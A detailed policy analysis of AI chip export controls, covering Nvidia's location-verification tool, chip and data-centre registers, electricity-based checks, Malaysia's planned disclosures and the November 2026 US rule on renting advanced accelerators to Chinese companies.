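Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. The number covered is not much more than the about 70,000 accelerators in Megaspeed's largest orders. The tool has moved beyond laboratory testing, but Nvidia has not yet shown that it works across most of the market.

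Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At that accuracy, Nvidia might not be able to tell whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia, but it could easily rule out Shanghai.

Operators see their own machines on the dashboard, and Nvidia also receives the data because it hosts the service. Unless a law or regulation required Nvidia to report anything suspicious, BIS would depend on the company to do so voluntarily. Under the June text, the department could require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding chips to provide the information it needed to keep a record of them.

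### Enforcing the requirement through contracts

Nvidia can impose this condition without a new law because neoclouds depend on it for chips. According to an earlier report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies similarly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before they receive any chips. If a data centre falls behind schedule, Nvidia can take the chips back.

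Nvidia declined to comment on that report and has not published the terms. If the report is accurate, the terms could help with two problems that a location check doesn't solve. A customer list would give Nvidia some idea of who will use the chips, and the right to reclaim them would discourage a neocloud from ordering servers for a building that doesn't exist. Neither term would help much if the neocloud lied and Nvidia didn't check.

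Contracts can also apply in places that American regulators cannot easily visit. Nvidia does not need an Indonesian court's help to refuse to ship to a company in Jakarta. It can tighten or relax its terms much faster than Congress can change a law. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced the requirement a few days before Huang testified, together with a new compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board. If political attention fades, Nvidia could enforce the requirement less strictly, and outsiders might not find out for a long time.

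The requirement also misses some of the most likely smuggling routes because it applies to neoclouds, while much of the known diversion involved brokers and resellers who sold complete servers. A buyer who plans to send machines to China will not install the program on them. Nvidia would notice that it was missing only if it had a list of the buyer's chips, which would require serial numbers from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

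### A seller that polices its customers

A designer makes money from the sales that these checks are meant to prevent. The usual answer is to threaten fines, which can reach twice the value of an illegal sale. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products. On a sale worth $100 it therefore earns about $75 and risks at most $200. If money were the only consideration, an illegal sale would pay unless the chance of the maximum fine was more than about 37%:

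75 ÷ 200 = 0.375

Real fines are often below the maximum, which would raise the required chance further. The calculation leaves out criminal charges, a possible loss of export rights and damage to Nvidia's reputation, which make a deliberate violation much less attractive. But a company can also profit from failing to look closely at a customer, which is much harder for investigators to prove than a deliberate violation.

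During the current chip shortage, Nvidia loses almost nothing by turning away a doubtful neocloud, because another customer will usually take the same chips at much the same price. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would be more tempted to keep some customers that it ought to investigate. A voluntary system that works well in 2026 could therefore get worse as chips become easier to buy.

Nvidia's lobbying is another reason not to leave the whole job to the company. The Business Times reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. According to Techkoll, Huang has argued that China should be able to buy older generations of chips so that it remains dependent on American technology. This is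 a legitimate position on trade policy, but somebody who holds it may be slower to treat an unclear case as smuggling.

The reporting duty therefore matters more than the choice of mechanism. The May 2025 bill would have required a licence holder with credible information about diversion to tell BIS. The June text only allows the department to require reports when a check fails, after companies have had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A grace period makes sense because most failed checks will have innocent causes. But if the final rule contained no reporting duty, Nvidia could know that thousands of chips had stopped responding without BIS finding out.

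Customers have a different worry about Nvidia holding this information. Telemetry shows how busy a neocloud's machines are, and a customer list shows whom it serves. Nvidia could use both to judge how much the neocloud would pay for chips, or which of the neocloud's rivals should get more of them. Regulators could reduce this risk by having an independent body run the landmarks and receive only the chip's identity and response time. Nvidia would still have to build the feature, but it would not need to see data about its customers' business to prove where a chip was.

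### Chips already sold and chips made by others

Old chips would become a smaller problem for a designer as new ones shipped. If capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year, accelerators shipped after a requirement took effect would make up 60% of total capacity after one year and 84% after two. A firmware update can also add tracking to some older models, although a smuggler has no reason to install it. The June text would cover older chips again when an owner transferred them within a foreign country. Honest second-hand dealers would then have to arrange a check, which illegal buyers would skip.

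The share would be lower for a group that needed only a few hundred accelerators, because it could buy used H100s for years after every new chip had a location check, however much the total stock grew.

Congress can require the same checks from AMD, Google and Amazon, which are American companies, but Huawei will not add an American location check to its Ascend chips. If those chips improve and Huawei can make enough of them, a buyer in Indonesia who dislikes tracking could choose them instead. The June text provides for this by requiring a yearly comparison of foreign and American chips. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and were inconsistent with national security, and if existing export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips in large numbers. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case.

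Under those conditions, the department could not drop the checks just because Nvidia complained about a lost order. The conditions would also be hard to meet soon, because Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, which leaves Huawei with few to sell abroad.

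## Registers of chips and large computing clusters

A location check or an inspection requires a list of the chips that should be there. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives the company a private list of some of its chips. Governments could keep registers of chips or of facilities. A chip register has an entry for each accelerator and records each change of owner. A facility register lists the location and computing power of sites above a certain size, but not their individual chips.

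If an operator in Malaysia secretly sold 800 of its 20,000 H100s to a broker, an inspector with a chip register could find out which 800 were missing. A facility register would probably not reveal the sale, because the site would still be about the same size. But a facility register would be much shorter and could cover a building full of any type of chip.

### What a chip register would record

Proposed registers would have broadly similar entries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the serial number, past owners, declared use and every transfer. The draft treaty that Rahman used to test distributed training, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds the type of chip, its location and its links to other chips, which affect how useful it is for training.

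*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. A complete system would also need reports from operators, repairers and recyclers:

| Event | Who would report it | Change to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | design house | opens the entry |
| Sale | seller and buyer | new owner |
| Installation or move | data-centre operator | new address |
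| Repair | operator and repairer | temporary holder, or a replacement chip |
| Scrapping | owner and recycler | closes the entry |
| Loss or theft | last recorded owner | marks the chip as missing |

Missing chips are easier to notice if both the seller and the buyer report each sale. If a server maker reports sending 200 machines to Bangkok and nobody reports receiving them, an official can start asking questions within weeks. The draft treaty goes further and requires 14 days' notice before any transfer, even within one country. That would be easy for a company moving a whole cluster, which takes months to plan, but awkward for one that needs to replace a faulty chip the next day.

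*ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a blog post, proposes that a non-profit organisation run such a register and record rentals as well as sales. Rental records would help to show who uses a chip, but cloud customers sometimes rent one for an hour, so recording every rental would produce far more updates than recording sales. Cloud companies already keep this information in their billing systems.

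Registers need proof that scrapped chips have been destroyed. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate found in the study of A100s and H100s, the owners of a million accelerators would remove about 4,500 a year. If owners could take a chip off the register just by reporting it as scrapped, a smuggler could falsely report working chips as scrapped and sell them. The draft treaty therefore forbids countries to destroy AI chips without oversight. A recycler could check each chip's identity and shred it in front of an inspector.

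A lost chip should stay on the register as missing, with the name of its last owner, so that investigators can recognise it if it turns up. The entry should also refer to the chip's cryptographic key, if it has one, because the serial number on a board doesn't always stay with the chip.

New chips are relatively easy to register because their entries would begin at only a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen that could make chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. It also mentions a proposal to keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database that is very hard to alter secretly. A blockchain would stop somebody from deleting an old entry, but it wouldn't help anyone notice that a new one was false.

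### Checking the register against the racks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates a chip register as highly feasible in less than a year. That estimate assumes political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and no government has yet shown that much support for tracking chips. Under their plan, countries would declare which data centres hold AI chips and how many each holds, and inspectors would visit to look for a random sample of the declared chips.

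The sample can be fairly small:

chance of finding a gap ≈ 1 − (1 − share of servers missing)^(servers checked)

If 5% of a site's servers are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of noticing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector has to check about 300 for the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so a data centre with 2,500 servers needs little more work than one with 1,000. The inspector, not the operator, has to choose the servers, and should check their chips' signatures as well as the labels.

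An operator could also borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras inside the halls and joint monitoring of everything that goes in or out, as some arms control treaties have required at missile factories. Between visits, the register's staff could query chips over the network, which the ohgood proposal describes as a cheap form of inspection that doesn't give perfect proof.

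The initial list of existing chips is harder to get right. Millions of accelerators were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart, writing that year, knew of no central record of them. An owner who never declared a chip would not have to account for it later, and could combine it with registered chips for a secret training run.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Many proposals compare a chip register to the accounts that countries keep of their uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those accounts by asking each plant for its stocks and its deliveries, then measuring what is there:

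material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same calculation works for a data centre. If an operator starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 1,000 and sends away 400, it should have 20,600. If inspectors count 20,480, 120 chips are missing from the count, the equivalent of 15 eight-chip servers.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in bulk. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% can be off by 80 kilograms. Chips can be counted one by one, so any difference between the records and the count is either a mistake in the records or a missing chip.

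The comparison with plutonium is weaker once a chip has disappeared, because plutonium gives off radiation that border guards can detect, whereas a stolen H100 looks much like any other computer part. A company can also rent a chip and use it over the internet while it stays in its registered rack, which is impossible with plutonium. Most countries have accepted IAEA inspections by treaty, but no treaty gives anyone a right to inspect data centres for chips.

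The number of chips that matters also changes over time. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium depends on physics, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of about three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A register that could safely ignore 1,000 missing chips at first might therefore need to account for them later. On the other hand, chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

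### The American threshold of 10^20 operations per second

The United States began with a reporting requirement for facilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies and individuals to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. It did not require them to list the chips. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order covered any cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

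The order did not specify the precision of those operations, and this changed the answer by a factor of two. For an H100:

16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 chips

The 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 in 2024 would have been 1% below the threshold measured at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Chip makers also quote a higher speed that assumes the chip skips zeros, known as sparsity. By that measure, about 25,000 H100s would have reached the threshold at 8 bits. The TPP measure in US export rules largely avoids these discrepancies.

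BIS proposed more detailed terms in September 2024. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would ignore sparsity when calculating a cluster's speed, and the minimum link speed would rise to 300 gigabits per second. BIS also dropped the condition that all the machines had to be in one data centre, so two nearby buildings with fast links between them could count as one cluster. It still didn't say whether to calculate speed at 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

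Companies would have reported each quarter on their plans for the next six months. A company that expected to open a cluster in September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were over its thresholds, which also covered large training runs. It estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

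The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) said the order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. The complaint was about the whole order, which covered much more than computing clusters. It is not very convincing for the cluster reports, since 330 hours is about two months' work for one employee at a company that has spent more than a billion dollars on chips.

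### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which linked permission to buy chips to reporting. It put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, countries such as China could buy nothing, and most other countries could buy with restrictions.

Lennart Heim of RAND explained the conditions for the middle group in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript. An order of up to about 1,700 H100s needed only a notification. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s. A company that wanted to build at larger scale could apply to become a "validated end user", an existing status that BIS updated for data centres, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.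 Companies from the allied group could get one authorisation for the whole middle group, while a company such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates would need a new one for each country.

In return, these companies had to confirm to BIS twice a year that they could account for all their chips. They also had to accept inspections and protect the buildings and any AI models inside them. The system gave operators a reason to report, because those who refused would lose their easy access to chips, whereas the 2023 order offered companies nothing for reporting.

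Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, told ChinaTalk that checking data centres without knowing all their locations was "like finding a needle in a haystack". The twice-yearly accounts would have given BIS a starting list of the largest foreign sites. They would have left out many small ones, including any that smugglers supplied through repeated orders of fewer than 1,700 chips.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. That month BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it, and promised to issue a formal notice and a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened companies with paperwork, stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

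The diplomatic objection to the country groups was reasonable, since the middle group included friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, but it did not apply to counting chips. BIS could have dropped the groups and kept the twice-yearly accounts for every large data centre abroad.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would require permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Licence applications could start a register by recording the chips' intended first destination, but they would not show where the chips went later. The draft did not take effect in that form, and buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could generally still import accelerators without a licence until November.

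### Registers based on electricity

The European Union already has a register of data centres, though its purpose is to save energy. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report every year to a European database, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. Operators report details such as floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. The public cannot see the figures for individual sites, only totals.

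Five hundred kilowatts can power about 49 eight-chip H100 servers, or 390 chips, so the threshold covers quite small AI clusters. But the operator doesn't have to list its accelerators, so a site full of H100s could report the same power as one that stores hospital records. An official with access to the individual reports could look for sites that use a lot of power in a small space, because a rack of GB300s draws more than 100 kilowatts and an ordinary rack usually draws about ten. That would be a good way to choose sites to visit, but it would not show how many chips were there or who owned them.

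Scher and Thiergart give one megawatt as an example threshold for an AI treaty. They equate this with about 1,000 H100s and expect that thousands to tens of thousands of data centres would have to register. Their chip count is a little high, since Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives about 700 H100s per megawatt once cooling and other equipment are included. They would also consider registering data centres without AI chips, because an owner could install some later.

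In November 2026, US Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer proposed requiring AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Like the EU's database, this would list data centres but not track the chips in them.

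| Register | Threshold | H100s at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | more than 16 H100s | 17 |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | about 390 |
| Scher and Thiergart's example | 1 megawatt | about 700 to 1,000 |
| Barragán and Beyer's bill | 50 megawatts | about 36,000 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | about 50,500 or 101,000 |

As chips improve, a site can hold more computing power without exceeding a fixed threshold in megawatts. If performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a one-megawatt site will hold about ten times as much computing power after five years. If the threshold is in operations per second, new sites reach it with less and less electricity, so more of them have to register unless the government raises it.

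### Malaysia's plan and power records

As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a register of individual AI chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department collect information for a record of exported chips. Malaysia has proposed something closer to a register of facilities that includes chip counts.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia has controlled exports of American AI chips since 2025, but that control is hard to enforce without knowing how many arrived. Johari also said he saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, if it had bought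 GPUs for its own data centres. The new declarations would at least help officials find out whether such a company had installed the GPUs.

Malaysia's government would compare declared chip imports with electricity use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. This would catch a large diversion but not a moderate one. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, the servers should draw up to 12.75 megawatts. A reading of 8 megawatts could mean that all the servers are there and fairly busy, or that 37% are missing and the rest are running at full power.

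According to Tom's Hardware, this variation in power use and the lack of physical audits are weaknesses of the plan. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI and other work. A dishonest operator could exploit this by running old, inefficient chips to keep the meter reading high.

Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. The charge is mainly meant to free up power for others, but it would also raise the cost of leasing a site for servers that are really going to China.

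### Finding sites that nobody declared

Outsiders can check a facility register by making their own list of large data centres and looking for sites that appear on only one list. The number and size of the cooling units in satellite images roughly indicate how much power the computers use, and Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites partly this way. Goodrich told ChinaTalk that the extra fans and cooling tanks of AI data centres are visible even from the road in Loudoun County, Virginia.

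Infrared images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run continuously. In 2025, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines supplying xAI's Colossus 1 were in use. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then published thermal photographs taken from an aircraft that showed 33 giving off heat.

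Grid records are another check, because the operator of a site that needs 100 megawatts normally has to apply for a connection years in advance. A government can require its own electricity companies to hand over these records. It would have to rely on spies or public documents to learn about sites in an uncooperative country, where the owners might also generate their own power.

These methods work well for a register with a threshold like the 2023 order's. Even 50,500 H100s need a site of about 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The methods work poorly at one megawatt. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They also cite an estimate that around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts. Satellite images cannot reliably show which of these contain AI chips.

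Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a developer could spread a training run over many small sites but would still need to get the chips from one of a few manufacturers. They point out that most data-centre electricity went to work other than AI in 2024, so a register of buildings would burden many companies that own no accelerators. Some sites run classified government networks and could not easily admit foreign inspectors. These are good reasons to prefer a chip register for a treaty between rivals. Scher and Thiergart accept that a facility register may be enough for regulating companies at home, where officials can demand electricity bills and employees can report violations.

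### Adding gaming cards to the register

A register of all the AI chips shipped by late 2025 would have had about 20 million entries. Adding the 193 million gaming cards that Peddie expects to be in use by 2030 would make it about 11 times as long. The multiple would be smaller by 2030, because the number of AI chips is growing quickly.

The number of people who have to report would grow much more. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and each could update its entries automatically. The gaming cards belong to at least tens of millions of households. If each card changed owner or address once every four years, owners would have to send 48 million updates a year. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, so that would be more than 80,000 updates a year for each employee.

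Inspectors could not correct the errors either. If 1% of the entries for gaming cards were wrong, they would have to look for almost two million cards, nearly all in private homes. Scher and Thiergart also warn that monitoring consumer hardware could create major privacy problems.

A facility register can cover gaming cards in bulk without listing individual cards. The EU's power threshold for reporting applies whatever chips a data centre contains, so a hall with about 1,100 RTX 4090s would have to report. A home with one card uses less than a thousandth of that threshold.

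## Data-centre operators: the remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy H100s could rent them in another country. US export law controlled where a chip went, and renting a chip does not move it. The customer could send a program and training data to a data centre in Malaysia and download the finished model a few weeks later.

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was sensible when companies mostly rented servers to host websites. After the AI chip controls of October 2022, however, it meant that a company in Shenzhen could rent thousands of the H100s it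 could not import.

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Much of the work falls on data-centre operators, who have to find out which customers are Chinese and how much computing power they use.

### Earlier steps

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have given BIS information without barring ordinary Chinese customers from renting. It would not have covered a Singapore neocloud unless that company was reselling an American company's service. The proposal had not become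 a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet as it regulates exports. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill passed the House partly because the newer chip controls had exposed what many people saw as a gap in the agency's powers.

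In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, so Alibaba could not avoid the controls by having a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. But the subsidiary could still rent them, and Alibaba's Apex agreed to rent chips from Megaspeed.

### When the rule requires a licence

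The November rule works without the Remote Access Security Act because it attaches a condition to the export of the chip. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it applied at once while BIS collected comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, since a recent executive order changed the government's term.)

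A licence is necessary when all of these are true:

1. The chip or server belongs to one of the export categories for advanced AI hardware.
2. Somebody exports it, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
3. That person knows it will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for certain companies.
4. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

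The fourth condition depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where its users are. ByteDance's engineers in Singapore count as Chinese customers, while a French carmaker's laboratory in Shanghai does not. The third depends on knowledge, which US export law defines broadly. A company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by never asking who its customers are.

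The rule also covers chips that changed use after export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the person who has the chip may need a licence even if they took no part in the original sale. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks. It would need a licence before renting them all to a Chinese laboratory, even though the chips would never leave the building.

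As written, the rule also covers access through an intermediary. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rule's text, explains that computing power can be "for" a Chinese company even when the direct customer is from another country. This applies if the operator knows that the customer is training a model for the Chinese company, taking part in that training or supplying the company with a model.

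American data centres appear to be outside the rule, because a chip sold and used in the United States is never exported. This gap is strange but less dangerous, since US officials can subpoena the companies that run these data centres and inspect their buildings. The Remote Access Security Act would cover American data centres.

The legal argument for the rule is weaker when no chip moves. BIS treats a change in what a data centre does with its chips as a transfer within the country, but an operator could cite the 2009 opinion to argue that it has transferred nothing. If a court agreed, BIS would still control new shipments but would need the Act to regulate the use of chips already abroad.

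BIS also claims that some of the earlier renting was already illegal. It says the previous controls applied whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user and took more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. Wiley, by contrast, writes that export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access before November. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". A court might be reluctant to punish an operator for doing in 2025 what a published government opinion had seemed to allow.

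### Counting to 12 million

The limit is easy to convert into chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 eight-chip servers. The accelerators alone would cost about $19 million, and the whole site would need roughly a megawatt of electricity. At 30% of their peak speed, the servers could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. This is four times what it took to train Covenant-72B, but a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations in California's law. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a useful model, though not a leading one.

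| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | about 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | about 2,270 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | apparently doesn't count |

The last three rows depend on whether gaming cards count. Morrison Foerster lists the main categories as 3A090 and 4A090, excluding the part of 3A090 that covers high-bandwidth memory. Category 3A090 includes any gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so an RTX 4090 in a data centre should count towards the limit and an RTX 5090D should not. An operator in Singapore could apparently rent 10,000 RTX 5090Ds to a Chinese company without a licence, but the company has little reason to rent them because it can legally import the same cards.

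Several online marketplaces let people rent out the gaming cards in their home computers when they aren't using them. If 3,000 people in Thailand each rented one RTX 4090 to the same Chinese company, the total would be well over 12 million TPP, but the rule would probably not apply because the cards would be in homes rather than a data centre. The cards would be poorly suited to training a large model but could run many copies of a small one.

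BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. They don't need a dedicated cable to count as linked. Two buildings with 500 H100s each are individually under the limit, but together they reach 15.8 million TPP.

How the rule applies to unrelated operators is less clear. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of eight companies in eight countries, and trains one model across all of them with a method such as DiLoCo. Epoch AI estimates that this would waste about a third of the computing power, leaving the equivalent of 4,000 H100s. BIS could argue that the training run links the eight sites, but the operators might not know about one another.

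The agency's explanation of the rule also switches between "an entity" and "companies" when describing who receives the computing power. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, each is far below the limit, but their combined total exceeds it. A cautious operator will count their chips together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

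TPP measures speed, so the limit ignores how long a customer uses the chips. A customer could use 750 H100s for three years without a licence, while another would need one to use 800 for an afternoon, even though the first does over a thousand times as much computing. A limit on total operations would be closer to what BIS wants to prevent, but a customer could reach it halfway through a job, whereas the operator can work out the TPP before signing the contract.

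### What operators have to learn about their customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. For example, if a new firm in Singapore wants 2,000 accelerators, a data-centre operator should find out who owns the firm, who owns its parent, and whom it serves.

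The ownership checks are similar to those that banks make when they open an account for a company. Cloud companies already collect some of the information, such as billing addresses and payment details, but these don't show who owns the customer. Some countries keep public registers of company owners, while others make the owners almost impossible to identify. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS wanted the checks partly to stop companies from avoiding the control by reorganising or splitting up.

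The operator may also need to know what the customer is computing, because the licence requirement has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts for people based on their past behaviour. ByteDance could use rented H100s to pick the next video in a TikTok feed if the required reports are filed. The exception would not cover a system that also generates text, images or software.

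The exception makes sense because recommending products poses little military threat. But the same accelerators can rank videos in the evening and train a chatbot overnight, and the operator would often have to rely on the customer to say which they were doing. The exception, as described, also leaves out cloud gaming, so a data centre that rendered games for Tencent on 2,300 RTX 4090s would seem to need a licence even though nobody was training a model there.

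BIS expects the whole rule to add about 970 reports a year, taking 440 hours and costing $16,720 in total. That is about 27 minutes per report, enough time to fill in a form but not to trace the owners of a shell company. Most of the cost to operators will come from those investigations and from turning away customers whose ownership they can't confirm.

### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Operators that were already supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS decides applications case by case.

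For example, a Malaysian operator that rents 2,000 H100s (31.6 million TPP) to a Chinese company can apply for a licence, or it can reduce the contract to about 750 chips and rent the other 1,250 to other customers. During the current shortage, it could probably find those customers fairly quickly. If it applies, it should do so early, because it must have the licence by the deadline, and US regulations normally give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president.

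An operator that does neither will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a neocloud that plans to double in size next year and needs to buy the chips from Nvidia, but much weaker for a company that has bought all the accelerators it wants and can repair them with second-hand parts. BIS could also put such a company on the Entity List.

### Five host countries and China's response

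The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For those American companies, the exporter only has to send BIS a report with the names and addresses of everyone involved, the destination and the chips' TPP. Microsoft can therefore expand its data centres in Malaysia with a report, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. Both need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

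The exemption is defensible, since American courts can reach Microsoft more easily than a neocloud in Johor. But it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local companies regardless of how carefully the local companies check their customers. The November rule also deleted most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, including the scheme that would have let foreign operators earn trusted status.

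Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. The smuggling cases easily explain the choice of Singapore and Malaysia, and one case involved Thailand. There is much less public evidence against Brazil. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions or tighter chip controls against any country that tolerates evasion.

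Host governments can help or hinder US enforcement. The GPU counts that Malaysia plans to collect would help an investigator estimate whether a site could exceed the limit, but would not show who was renting the chips. A government that has spent years attracting data centres may also be reluctant to help Washington turn away their customers.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Operators have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they address the 12 million limit and the method of adding sites together.

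China objected the day after the announcement. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

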